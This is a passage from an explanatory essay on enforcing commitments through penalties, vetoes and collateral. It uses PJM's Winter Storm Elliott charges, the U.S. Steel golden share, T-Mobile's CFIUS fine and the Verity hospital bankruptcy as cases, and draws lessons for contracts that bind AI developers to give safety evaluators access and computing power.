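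Bidders must list their validated production lines and the most doses each could make in 180 days. Those figures remain untested until somebody orders a batch. But the request addresses the fear that kept drugmakers away from the earlier plants, because it allows for a fee when the government takes over a filling line or disrupts commercial products. An AI developer that has to move a product launch to provide the computing power it promised could negotiate a similar payment, which would make the promise less costly to keep when chips are scarce.

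## Penalties for missing capacity: the PJM electricity market in December 2022

Emergent kept its readiness fees even though its vaccine plant was not ready. PJM Interconnection, which runs a 13-state electricity grid from Washington to Chicago, sets stricter terms for power plants. It pays them in advance to be available and charges them if they fail to deliver in an emergency. In December 2022 a winter storm forced about a quarter of the region's capacity out of service, and PJM charged the owners about $1.8 billion.

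### The charge for each missing megawatt

In a capacity market, a power plant earns money for being available as well as for the electricity it sells. PJM estimates how much capacity the region needs to keep shortages to about one every ten years, then buys it at auction. A plant that sells 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity receives the auction price for each megawatt on every day of a year that starts in June, even if PJM never calls on it. The region-wide price for 2022/2023 was $50 per megawatt per day, so the plant would get about $1.83 million for the year.

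PJM's earlier penalties were easy to escape. According to the D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, PJM used to excuse any failure outside management's control, which encouraged plant owners to blame somebody else. After an unexpectedly large number of plants failed in the cold of early 2014, PJM proposed tougher rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the market, accepted them in 2015.

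PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives the formula in force during the storm:

charge per MW for each five minutes = yearly net cost of a new plant per MW / (30 × 12)

The net cost of a new plant is the amount it would need from the capacity market each year, on top of its earnings from selling electricity. PJM divided this cost by the 30 hours of emergencies it expected each year to set the hourly charge, so a plant that missed all 30 hours would owe the full yearly cost of replacing it. In 2022/2023 that cost was roughly $90,000 per MW, which gave a charge of about $3,008 per MW for each hour, or $250.69 for each five minutes. Rates in some areas were slightly different.

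PJM calculates how much a plant must deliver by multiplying its commitment by a balancing ratio, the share of all committed capacity that the system needed at the time. The ratio averaged 82.1% during the storm, so a plant that had committed 100 MW had to deliver 82.1 MW. If it delivered nothing for ten hours, or 120 intervals, at a penalty rate of $250.69 per MW per interval, it owed 82.1 × 120 × $250.69, or $2.47 million.

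| A 100 MW plant in 2022/2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capacity payment for the year | $1.83 million |
| Charge for ten hours at 60 MW | $0.66 million |
| Charge for ten hours' absence | $2.47 million |
| Charge for absence throughout the storm emergency (about 23 hours) | $5.70 million |
| Most it could owe in a year | $13.5 million |
| Charge for absence during maintenance that PJM had approved | None |

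The annual cap was one and a half times the net cost of a new plant, or about $135,000 per MW. A plant that delivered nothing would reach it after roughly 45 hours at a balancing ratio of 100%.

PJM pays the money it collects from these charges to plants that deliver more than their share. PJM's *Performance Assessment Interval (PAI) Settlements* (2023) puts the average bonus during the storm at $193.15 per MW for each five minutes, about 77% of the main penalty rate. A 100 MW plant running at full output for ten hours would have exceeded its expected level by 17.9 MW and earned about $415,000 before any later reductions. PJM does not pay a bonus for output above the level it asked for, because plants chasing bonuses could upset the balance between supply and demand.

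### Winter Storm Elliott

Temperatures fell fast over the Christmas weekend of 2022. PJM had projected more than enough capacity for the winter, and the owners of about 99% of that capacity had confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist. At the peak of the storm, 24% of the region's capacity was unexpectedly offline, and gas plants made up about 70% of the outages, according to Utility Dive. PJM asked the public to use less electricity but did not have to cut anyone off, the American Public Power Association noted.

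The checklists had been a poor guide to readiness, and recent operation was a better one. Of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% suffered a forced outage. PJM had recommended that owners test idle units before the winter but had not required it.

The emergency lasted 277 five-minute intervals over two days. PJM charged about 750 plants and other providers a total of $1.80 billion, or 83% of the $2.17 billion they earned from the capacity market that year.

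### Why PJM could calculate the charges

PJM began billing in March 2023, less than four months after the storm. It could do this because each plant had promised a number of megawatts, a meter recorded how many it delivered, and PJM decided when the emergency started and ended. PJM had no direct financial reason to declare an emergency, since it does not keep the charges. It also did not have to prove how much a plant's shortfall had cost anyone, which would have been difficult because no customer lost power. The penalty formula instead uses the cost of replacement capacity. American contract law accepts this kind of advance estimate more readily than a figure chosen to deter breach.

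An outsider who could read usage records could use them to measure whether a developer provided the reserved computing power. The parties also need to agree on which event starts the time limit for giving evaluators access. An evaluator's written request would be a clearer trigger than "major new models", a term the 2024 US testing agreements left undefined.

PJM still had to use judgement in some cases. Owners owed no penalty for capacity that was on approved maintenance or that PJM had chosen not to use, and staff sometimes had to review operators' logs and conversations case by case to establish which plants were exempt.

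PJM also paid energy efficiency companies without measuring what they saved during the storm. These companies sell capacity by reducing demand, for example through better lighting, and PJM credits them with savings estimated in a report that it approves before the year begins. They automatically received credit for 1,720.9 MW of extra performance in every interval, worth about $92 million at the average bonus rate before later reductions. PJM later recommended a review of how it measures these savings. Similarly, if an AI developer reported its safety staffing only once a year, the other parties to the contract would have to trust that the staffing stayed in place between reports.

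### The complaints and the settlement

Generators filed 15 complaints with FERC between March and June 2023. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023) summarises their main arguments: PJM had forecast demand badly, had not followed the proper steps before declaring an emergency, and had penalised plants it never asked to run. Utility Dive reported that a group of plant owners in Illinois argued that their area had not been in an emergency, and that PJM had broken its rules by continuing to export power to other regions.

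Owners therefore mostly disputed PJM's own conduct rather than the meter readings. They could do this because PJM had made the forecasts and given the orders as well as declaring the emergency. An access contract could reduce this problem by having one body operate the system and another decide whether a breach occurred.

PJM asked FERC to arrange settlement talks. Constellation and Vistra, two large companies that were due big bonuses, opposed the talks because lower charges would reduce their payments. FERC preferred a settlement to "years of ongoing litigation" and appointed a judge to oversee the talks. In September 2023, 81 parties agreed to cut the charges by 31.7%. In its filing, PJM (2023) admitted no wrongdoing and described the compromise as purely financial. FERC approved the settlement that December, leaving about $1.2 billion in charges, according to Reuters' *FERC Approves $1.2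 Billion PJM Settlement for Outages During 2022 Storm*.

For the 100 MW plant that missed ten hours, the settlement would have reduced the charge from $2.47 million to $1.69 million, slightly less than its capacity payment for the year. In the earlier formula for when breach pays, the recovered share r was at most 0.68 for owners who settled, still more than the 46% that Ohio recovered from General Motors. Part of the reason may be that the companies owed bonuses had a direct interest in making the other plants pay, whereas Ohio wanted GM's next factory.

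Under the settlement, an owner that failed to pay its reduced charge would owe the full original amount again. This term would be worth copying because it gives a company that has negotiated a discount a strong reason to pay on time.

### Plant owners that went bankrupt

Under the rules at the time of the storm, owners had three months to pay the charges. S&P Global reported that in April 2023 FERC let them spread the payments over nine monthly bills, with interest, to reduce the risk of defaults. Owners who owed about 70% of the total chose the longer schedule.

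PJM collected 97.4% of the charges on its March bill. Many companies owned both plants that had failed and plants that had earned bonuses, and offsetting the charges against the bonuses reduced the total owed from $1.82 billion to $1.30 billion. PJM also held back a quarter of the first month's bonuses in case some owners did not pay, and released most of that money once it knew how much it had collected. The bonus recipients therefore carried the risk of unpaid charges.

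Smaller owners were more vulnerable. Lincoln Power, a subsidiary of the investment firm Carlyle, owned two gas plants in Illinois and faced $38.9 million in charges. This was "a multiple" of the plants' annual revenue, according to a court filing quoted by Utility Dive. Lincoln filed for bankruptcy on 31 March 2023. *Illinois Power Plant Owner Files For Ch. 11 With $158M Debt* (Archer, 2023) reported that the company blamed the charges for making its existing debt unsustainable. But the plants were already running short of cash because of low auction prices, so the storm may only have hastened the bankruptcy.

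Two other owners ended up in bankruptcy. Heritage Power filed in January, before PJM sent its first bills for the storm. EFS Parlin had defaulted by April. The 31.7% reduction did not apply to any of the three companies.

According to S&P Global, PJM and Lincoln agreed on claims totaling $42.8 million, of which collateral covered only $2.2 million. Scherling (2023) told PJM's members in *Agreement Between PJM and Lincoln Power, L.L.C., et al* that PJM could keep that collateral and some payments it had already withheld. The rest became an unsecured claim, which ranks behind the claims of lenders that hold collateral. If unsecured creditors had received 10% of what they were owed, a hypothetical figure, PJM would have collected another $4.1 million, for a total of about $6.3 million, or 15% of the claim, not counting the withheld payments.

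The deal also let Lincoln sell the plants free of the charges. Bloomberg Law's *Lincoln Power Strikes $43 Million Bankruptcy Settlement With PJM* (2023) explains that the dispute would otherwise have lowered the sale price. Carlyle and Cogentrix, the company that managed the plants, could not buy them, so the existing owner could not escape the debt and keep the plants. The buyer would join PJM under a new agreement. This kept the capacity available to the grid but left the penalty with companies that would soon have no plants to operate.

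PJM held far too little collateral to cover penalties of this size. Lincoln's two plants could generate roughly 800 MW. If they had sold all of it as capacity, they could have owed up to $108 million in a year under the cap, about 49 times the collateral. Requiring full collateral would hardly have been practical, because an owner would have had to set aside $135,000 per MW to earn $18,250. A cap so far above what a small company can pay does little to deter it, because bankruptcy limits the company's losses.

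Lincoln was also a separate company from Carlyle, and PJM's claim was against the bankrupt subsidiaries. A funder that signs a contract with a developer's subsidiary could likewise end up with a claim only against a bankrupt subsidiary, unless the parent guarantees the subsidiary's debts.

### A lower cap and tougher tests

After the storm, PJM argued that the cap was too high. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024), PJM said a plant could lose about 7.5 years of capacity payments from a single event, which might discourage owners from selling capacity. In January 2024 FERC let PJM set the cap at 150% of what a plant earns in the main auction for that year. At the 2022/2023 price, the change would have reduced the cap from about $135,000 per MW to $27,375. The charge for each missing megawatt stayed the same.

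Penalties were capped at 7.5 years of payments, but no plant reached the cap during Elliott. At the average balancing ratio, a plant that produced nothing throughout the emergency owed about $57,000 per MW, or just over three years of payments, which could still ruin a small owner. Under the new cap, the same plant would owe less than half as much.

Opponents thought the old penalties had been mild enough. Vistra pointed out that even after such widespread failures, PJM was taking back only 83% of what the failing plants had earned that year. A coalition of public interest groups added that these plants had collected capacity payments for many years without an emergency. It also noted that developers had built 31,000 MW of new gas plants since the stricter rules began, so the old cap did not seem to have deterred investors. After the settlement, the failing plants as a group would keep about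 $940 million of their capacity payments for the year of the storm.

The rarity of emergencies strengthens the critics' argument. Suppose an owner sells capacity from a plant that cannot run, and an emergency as long as Elliott happens once every five years. The expected charge was about $11,400 per MW a year under the old cap, already well below the $18,250 the owner received, and it falls to $5,475 under the new one. A penalty capped at 150% of the yearly fee can offset the fee only if the plant reaches the cap in at least two years out of three. The formula assumed 30 hours of emergencies a year, and if there are far fewer, the hourly charge is too low to deter such an owner.

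Because the cap is low and the capacity year starts in June, a plant could also reach the cap during a summer heatwave and face no further penalties that winter. Constellation calculated that a plant that produced no power could have reached the cap after only 4.4 hours in 2024/2025. PJM replied that few plants fail completely, and that a plant that does also loses the chance to sell electricity when prices are high. Prices peaked at about $3,700 per megawatt-hour during Elliott, so this loss could exceed the penalty.

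PJM mainly used tests to address the problem of owners whose plants cannot run. Under the rules FERC approved in January 2024, most plants must prove their capacity in both summer and winter. PJM can also order a plant to start at short notice, charge the owner if it fails, and test it again. PJM's independent market monitor objected that a test cannot reproduce the extreme weather and other stresses of a real emergency. FERC accepted that winter tests might take place in milder conditions, but thought they would still show whether a plant could start in the cold. PJM's data support this, since PJM attributed more than 80% of the outages during Elliott to mechanical problems rather than a lack of fuel. The tests would be less useful for a plant whose owner had not secured a gas supply.

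PJM also began basing the amount of capacity each plant can sell on the plant's expected contribution when the system is under strain. This sensibly reduces the penalty's burden, because the owner of a plant that tends to fail in the cold can sell less capacity and is paid less. In July 2023, FERC had already narrowed the kinds of emergency that trigger charges. This spares owners from charges when supplies are not short, but it also makes penalties rarer.

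### Performance in later cold weather

Plants did much better in the cold spell of January 2024. Forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW, according to PA Environment Daily (2024), compared with about 47,000 MW during Elliott. Fear of more charges may have helped, since PJM had first applied these rules on a wide scale during Elliott. But PJM also credited steadier gas supplies, with fewer frozen wells and limited pipeline disruption, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed. The same hourly rate did not prevent the 2022 outages.

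By 2025 low auction prices were no longer the main concern. OPSI (2025), an organisation of state utility regulators in the region, told FERC that supply was so tight that the next few auctions would very probably pay enough to cover any plausible penalty "several times over". It argued that this supported requiring more plants to offer their capacity, because owners could no longer say that the penalties made selling too risky. But high prices also make the penalties easier to afford. At a hypothetical auction price of $250 per MW a day and the 2022 penalty rate, a plant that missed an emergency as long as Elliott would still keep about $34,000 of the $91,250 per MW it was paid for the year.

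## Binding the buyer of a company: U.S. Steel and T-Mobile

PJM let Lincoln Power sell its two plants without making the buyer liable for the storm penalties. A government that has to approve a sale can withhold approval until the buyer accepts duties of its own. The United States did this in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. Nippon Steel agreed to keep U.S. Steel's plants open until set dates, and the government obtained a veto over closing them earlier.

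### How approval becomes a contract

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can require a signed national security agreement before it approves a purchase. The government has the most bargaining power then, because the buyer cannot safely complete the purchase without clearance. The White House Accord falls short of CFIUS's four-part standard.

President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel shortly before he left office. On 13 June 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that made lifting the prohibition conditional on a national security agreement, according to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. The agreement took effect the same day, and the sale closed on 18 June. Nippon Steel signed the agreement alongside its American subsidiary, so the government has a claim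 against the parent company, which PJM did not have against Lincoln Power's owner, Carlyle.

Federal agencies then monitor compliance, in this case the Treasury and Commerce departments. CFIUS says it can fine a company for a breach, negotiate a plan to fix it, seek a court order, or reopen its review of the purchase. Reopening the review is the most serious, since it could lead to new conditions on a business the buyer has already paid for. For a minor first violation, the committee may send only a letter, though it can count that violation against the company if there is another. The committee also invites tips from the public and encourages companies to report their own violations.

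### What Nippon Steel promised

U.S. Steel said in June 2025 that nobody had published the complete agreement, but many of its terms appear in U.S. Steel's corporate charter or in the companies' statements. S&P Global gives the end dates for the plants and the pricing rule. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) and SteelOrbis' *Nippon Steel and US Steel partnership completed* (2025) list most of the other duties.

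| Duty | End date |
|---|---|
| Not to close, idle or sell Granite City Works in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Not to close, idle or sell any other U.S. Steel plant | 18 June 2035 |
| Invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel | End of 2028 |
| Keep the company's name and its Pittsburgh headquarters | None reported |
| Keep production and jobs in the United States | None reported |
| Keep a majority of US citizens on the board | None reported |
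| Accept one director appointed by the government | None reported |
| Keep average spot prices at 85% or more of a market index over any six months | None reported |

The duties to keep plants open have exceptions for temporary idling and for acts of God. Holland and Alper reported for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the promised investment at $14 billion, not $11 billion. The law firm Cravath notes that the $11 billion includes the initial spending, but not the later spending, on a new plant that the companies would finish after 2028, so Lutnick's figure may include both.

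It is easier to check whether Nippon Steel has spent the money than whether the agreement increased its spending. U.S. Steel spent $350 million relining its largest blast furnace, at Gary Works in Indiana. SteelOrbis' *US Steel returns blast furnace No. 14 at Gary Works to service* reports that this counts towards the $11 billion, although the board had called it critical maintenance needed to keep supplying customers. Any owner that wanted to keep the plant would probably have paid for it. An AI developer could similarly meet a promise of computing power for safety work by counting tests it would have run anyway, unless the contract set a baseline and counted only the computing hours above it.

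### The golden share

A golden share is a single share that gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel is called Class G preferred stock. According to Cravath, the government cannot sell it and, unlike with its Intel shares, cannot expect to profit from it.

While the duties last, U.S. Steel needs written consent to close or idle a plant, reduce the promised investment, move its headquarters, or transfer production or jobs abroad. It also needs consent to buy competing American businesses. These rules are in the charter, so a manager who closed a plant without consent would violate both the charter and the company's agreement with the government.

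According to The Daily Upside, Nippon Steel wanted the share's powers to end after three or four years, but US officials refused. Lutnick called the share "perpetual", which is only partly accurate, because the government keeps the share indefinitely but on the reported terms its veto over closing Granite City lasts only until June 2027.

The charter gives the power to consent to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president, that power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but the charter's wording does not support this.

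### Granite City

U.S. Steel had shut down one of Granite City's two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023. The plant could no longer make its own steel, but it still rolled slabs from elsewhere into sheet. In early September 2025, less than three months after the sale, the company told the plant's roughly 800 workers that it would stop processing slabs there, probably in November. Mills in Pennsylvania and Indiana would do the work instead.

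U.S. Steel could have argued that this was not a breach, either because a staffed plant in working order was not idle or because the exception for temporary idling applied. The company told Manufacturing Dive that it had no plans to idle the plant or lay anyone off. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the workers would keep their full pay and maintain the plant so that it could restart if circumstances changed.

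Lutnick called U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, to say he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). In a television interview, Lutnick called the plan to pay workers at an idle plant "nonsense". On 19 September, U.S. Steel announced that it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City "indefinitely".

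Three days later the White House said it had blocked the decision by threatening to use the share. U.S. Steel declined to discuss that claim, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). The United Steelworkers union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of Nippon Steel's commitments, and the company said it was complying in full. Trump never formally used the veto, so nobody had to decide what "idle" meant. A clearer clause would have set a minimum tonnage per quarter. In an AI contract, a promise to keep safety researchers employed has the same gap if the developer can pay them but give them no computing power.

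The government had not yet filled its board seat when this happened. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*, Trump (2025) appointed a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, as the government's director on 20 November, five months after the sale. He also made a Commerce official, William Kimmitt, responsible for the consent decisions. A director can learn of a plan to close a plant while the board is still discussing it, whereas in September the company had already told its workers.

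In December 2025 U.S. Steel began restarting one of Granite City's two blast furnaces. U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2026) announced on 30 March that the furnace was producing steel again, with about 400 new employees. The company attributed the restart to customer demand. Arslan (2026), in *US Steel's blast furnace No. 14 reline at Gary Works enters execution*, adds that the furnace also covered for No. 14 at Gary Works, which the company was taking out of service for about 100 days.

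The golden share therefore does little to explain the restart. Under the published terms, the government could stop U.S. Steel from closing the plant but could not order it to restart a furnace. The Gary furnace returned to service in September 2026, which removed one of the reasons for running Granite City's. U.S. Steel does not appear to have announced any change at Granite City since then, but it will be free to close the plant from 18 June 2027.

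Workers may get some protection from a separate contract. In November 2026 the union reached a tentative agreement with U.S. Steel that covers more than 10,000 workers in six states, including Illinois, and commits the company to invest $4.5 billion at unionised sites. The union said this gave workers more security than the national security agreement alone, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). If members ratify the contract, the union will be able to enforce it directly, but it can only ask the government to enforce the national security agreement. An evaluator whose access depended on an agreement between a developer and the government could likewise only ask the government to act.

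### T-Mobile's fine

T-Mobile, the American mobile phone company, is majority-owned by Deutsche Telekom of Germany. It signed a national security agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint, a rival. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile broke the agreement by failing to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. T-Mobile also failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. CFIUS sent the company a penalty notice in 2023 and settled the case in 2024 for $60 million, the committee's largest fine to date.

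T-Mobile gave a milder account. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), the company blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the problems affected information from "a small number of law enforcement information requests", that the information never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter in a timely manner. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security but has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

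The committee has not said how it first learned of the incidents. Both accounts indicate that T-Mobile reported at least some of them, so the committee probably relied partly on the company to reveal its own breach. The public learned of the case in August 2024, more than three years after the last incident. CFIUS normally keeps its cases confidential, but it can disclose more about a company that has already made its agreement public, as T-Mobile had.

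A contract that relies on a company's own reports should penalize unreported failures more than reported ones. Suppose a developer would owe $10 million for a security failure it reports within three days and $30 million for one that monitors find later. The developer would expect to save money by keeping quiet only if it thought the chance of discovery was below one in three. If the penalties were the same, it would expect to save money by keeping quiet unless discovery was certain.

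CFIUS rarely fined anyone before 2023. Its website lists two fines from before that year, both of $1 million or less, and seven from 2023 and 2024. In one of the 2024 cases, a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left the post of security director vacant and the board's security committee unable to function. The company paid $8.5 million, which might not deter shareholders who want to get rid of a committee that constrains them. An agreement could discourage shareholders from emptying an oversight body by barring the decisions that need its approval until its seats are filled.

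In another case that year, a party filed papers with five material misstatements, including forged documents. CFIUS fined it $1.25 million, the maximum allowed, or $250,000 for each misstatement. CFIUS has since raised its maximum penalties and broadened the information it can demand from companies.

### Stopping a breach or pricing it

Fines would probably have worked less well than the threat of a veto at Granite City. Suppose that ending production there would have saved U.S. Steel a hypothetical $6 million a month. The savings from November 2025 to June 2027 would have been about $115 million, nearly twice the largest fine CFIUS has imposed. The committee might have set a higher fine, but the company would have given less weight to a fine that came later and that it might avoid by winning a dispute over the word "idle". The veto threat changed the company's plans in about two weeks, much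 less time than Ohio needed to get a refund from General Motors.

A veto would have been useless at T-Mobile, because nobody there decided to expose the data. A veto works only on a decision that its holder knows about in advance, such as closing a plant or ending an evaluator's contract. Poor security, slow answers and late reports usually involve no such decision, so a contract needs fines or withheld payments to deal with them. A developer could also revoke an evaluator's accounts overnight without telling the veto holder, so a veto over ending access would need a duty to give notice first.

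A veto can also hold a company to a promise that has become far more expensive to keep than it is worth, whereas a company facing a fine can pay the fine and stop keeping the promise. U.S. Steel had to keep sending slabs to Granite City when it would have preferred to process them elsewhere, and the government did not compensate it. If the holder of a veto can sell its consent, the two sides may still reach a sensible bargain, but the price will depend on what the holder wants.

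CFIUS has sometimes combined a fine with a remedy that removes the problem. In 2024 it found that several parties had failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when a sale closed. The foreign buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary, and the parties accepted an $18 million penalty. CFIUS could waive part of the penalty once the parties had completed the divestment and other remedial steps, which gave them a financial reason to complete them.

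### Objections to relying on merger review

A veto protects a plant only if the person who holds it is willing to use it. U.S. Steel's charter has no reported test for when the president should give or refuse consent. He could allow Granite City to close in exchange for something unrelated, and neither the workers nor the town would have grounds to object. Politics may also influence which plants get protection. In a post quoted by Transport Topics, the local member of Congress, Nikki Budzinski, said the company reversed its decision because "we put the pressure on".

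Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that direct presidential involvement in such an agreement was "virtually unprecedented". He added that it might matter little in practice, since the agencies report to the president. The charter bars anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace U.S. Steel's management, from acting for Trump. An access contract could go further and require whoever holds a veto to publish reasons for waiving it.

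Investors also complain that they cannot easily price a veto with no fixed criteria. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who reviewed foreign investments, knew of no earlier CFIUS agreement that required capital spending. He said investors would ask whether such terms would become "part of the CFIUS playbook". Buyers who expect them may offer less for American companies or stay away. Plotinsky also thought that the golden share achieved much the same as ordinary CFIUS conditions, which can include a government-approved director and guaranteed supplies. Fixed end dates, like those for the plants, would address part of the investors' complaint.

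The power also depends on a foreign buyer. U.S. Steel shut both of Granite City's furnaces before the sale without needing the federal government's consent. CFIUS would ordinarily have no role when SpaceX buys Cursor or Nvidia buys Hugging Face, because the buyers are American. A foreign company's purchase of an AI developer could allow the committee to intervene, but by law it can impose conditions only for security risks that arise from the purchase. Officials could argue that a foreign owner might end outside testing and leave dangerous flaws undiscovered. They would find it harder to justify a duty to fund safety research in general, although Nippon Steel's duties on prices and U.S. Steel's name suggest that a buyer eager to close the deal may accept terms only loosely connected to security.

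## When the contracting party goes bankrupt: Verity's hospitals and Carillion

California, like CFIUS, has approved a takeover on conditions that bound the new owner. In 2015 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, let the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital take control of six struggling hospitals on strict conditions, including that two of them stay open, with emergency services, for ten years. The hospital group, renamed Verity Health, filed for bankruptcy in August 2018, and a judge let it sell those two hospitals free of the conditions. In Britain, the contractor Carillion collapsed in January 2018 with about 420 public contracts. Almost all the services it ran continued because the government paid for them, but major work on two new hospitals stopped for at least 18 months.

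### How US bankruptcy law treats a promise

A company that files under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code reorganises or sells its business under court supervision, usually with its managers still in charge. The filing triggers an automatic stay, a halt on lawsuits and debt collection. According to PolicyRisk's *Executory Contracts and Unexpired Leases in Bankruptcy* (2026), the stay also governs the enforcement of unfinished contracts until the company decides what to do with them. A funder about to sue a developer over lost evaluator access would have to wait if the developer filed.

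The company makes that decision under section 365, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*. With the court's approval, it may assume (keep) an unfinished contract or reject it. To assume a contract it has broken, the company must fix the breach and compensate the other side, or show that it soon will. It must also give adequate assurance that it will perform in future. In a Chapter 11 case, it can usually wait to decide until the court confirms a reorganisation plan, unless the other side persuades the court to set an earlier deadline.

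Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy counts as breaching it immediately before the filing. The other party can claim damages, but only as an unsecured creditor. In a 2019 Supreme Court opinion that Reorg quoted, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that such creditors may typically receive "only cents on the dollar".

Suppose a foundation pays an AI developer $50 million for ten years of evaluator access, with a declining repayment clause. The developer goes bankrupt after four years and rejects the contract, so the foundation has a claim for $30 million. The developer's assets raise $2 billion. Secured lenders take $1.5 billion, and legal costs, wages and taxes take another $100 million. That leaves $400 million for unsecured creditors, who are owed $4 billion. They get 10 cents on the dollar, so the foundation collects $3 million.

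If the foundation had required a $10 million letter of credit at signing, the bank would owe it that money regardless of the bankruptcy. The foundation would also collect 10% of the remaining $20 million, for a total of $12 million. In the earlier formula for when breach is profitable, r would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. PJM, by comparison, held collateral for only about 5% of its agreed claims against Lincoln Power.

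A promisee cannot rely on a clause that ends or changes the contract if the developer goes bankrupt, because section 365 makes most such clauses unenforceable once a bankruptcy case has begun. A right to withhold payment after 30 days without access is more likely to be enforceable, because it depends on the developer's performance rather than its finances.

Many bankrupt companies sell their business instead of reorganising it. Under section 363(f), a company that meets certain conditions can sell assets free of other parties' interests in them, so the buyer does not inherit the old obligations. The company can also transfer many contracts to the buyer, even if those contracts prohibit transfer. A buyer could take over an evaluator's access agreement this way, but it would have little reason to take on a contract that costs money and may produce critical reports.

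Technology licensees have more protection. If a bankrupt company rejects a licence for its intellectual property, section 365(n) lets the licensee keep using the technology as long as it pays royalties, but the company does not have to keep updating it. The Supreme Court gave some protection to other contracts when it held that rejection "cannot rescind rights that the contract previously granted", according to SCOTUSblog's *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019). This helps a promisee that already has what it needs, such as permission to use a trademark, but does little for one that needs the company to keep doing something.

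The law firm Baker McKenzie points to a question the court left open. A right to a court order becomes an ordinary bankruptcy claim only if the breach also gives rise to a right to payment. An evaluator whose contract provided no money for a breach might therefore argue that its right to an order survived the bankruptcy. A judge would probably resist this argument, because it would undo much of the power to reject contracts. The argument would also be weaker if the contract provided for liquidated damages, which are otherwise one of the promisee's best protections.

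### The conditions on Verity's hospitals

The 2015 conditions required Verity's hospitals to maintain specified levels of emergency, intensive and cardiac care, and were written to bind "any and all current and future owners". After Verity filed for bankruptcy, its bankers contacted more than 170 potential buyers for O'Connor Hospital in San Jose and St. Louise Regional Hospital in Gilroy. Nobody bid against Santa Clara County, whose purchase agreement let it refuse to buy the hospitals if the conditions stayed in force.

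Xavier Becerra, who succeeded Harris as attorney general, argued that the conditions still applied, but he waived five that conflicted with the county's position as a public body. On 14 December 2018, his office told the court that he "does not object to the sale", given the conditions as he had clarified them. According to one of his senior lawyers, the office had drafted a footnote repeating his earlier objections and then left it out. At a hearing on 19 December, his lawyers said he did object to a sale without the conditions.

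Judge Ernest Robles of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California ruled against Becerra in the *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018). He held that Becerra had given up his objection in the December filing and was too late to revive it, because Verity and the county had relied on his words. Robles refused to consider evidence of what the lawyers had said to each other about the filing.

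Robles added that Verity could have sold the hospitals free of the conditions even without this mistake. He reasoned that the required service levels were "monetary obligations arising from the ownership of property", and therefore an interest that section 363(f) could remove. The section could remove them only if other law allowed it, so he turned to California's statute on hospital sales. The statute lets the attorney general review a nonprofit hospital's sale to a for-profit company, but not to a county, which already has a legal duty to care for the poor. Becerra could not identify a law that extended the conditions to the county, and Robles held that a sentence in the conditions could not expand the attorney general's powers.

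Becerra appealed and tried to halt the sale. In *Bankruptcy Should Not Be Used as a Means to Evade Responsibility*, the California Attorney General's Office complained that the county would not say which patient protections it would keep. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported the county's argument that a delay would wreck the deal and could close the hospitals. Robles agreed that a delay would probably reduce the care available to the public, according to KFF Health News' *California Attorney General And Santa Clara County Face Off Over Sale*. A district court also refused to intervene, and the $235 million sale closed on 1 March 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Bankrupt California hospital chain closes $235M sale*, so the ten-year duties lasted a little over three years.

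The ruling is narrower than that result suggests, because much of it concerns a badly drafted filing and the rest depends on the buyer being a county. When Verity tried to sell other hospitals to a for-profit company, Strategic Global Management, the attorney general had the power to review the deal. In September 2019 he approved it on condition that the hospitals stayed open for at least five years and provided set amounts of charity care, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Clears Way for Sale of Verity Hospitals, With Strings* (2019).

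That sale fell through, and St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles closed in 2020. Conditions attached to a sale bind nobody if the buyer never completes it. California could refuse to approve a bad buyer, but it could not force anyone to buy a hospital or force a company that had run out of money to keep one open.

### The terms for St. Francis

In 2020, Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain, agreed to buy St. Francis Medical Center from Verity. The deal was worth $350 million, including $200 million in cash and $47 million for capital improvements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California AG conditionally approves sale of nonprofit hospital to Prime Healthcare*. Prime accepted some conditions in its purchase agreement. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, imposed more, including extra spending on charity care and community services, and Verity asked the court to remove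 them.

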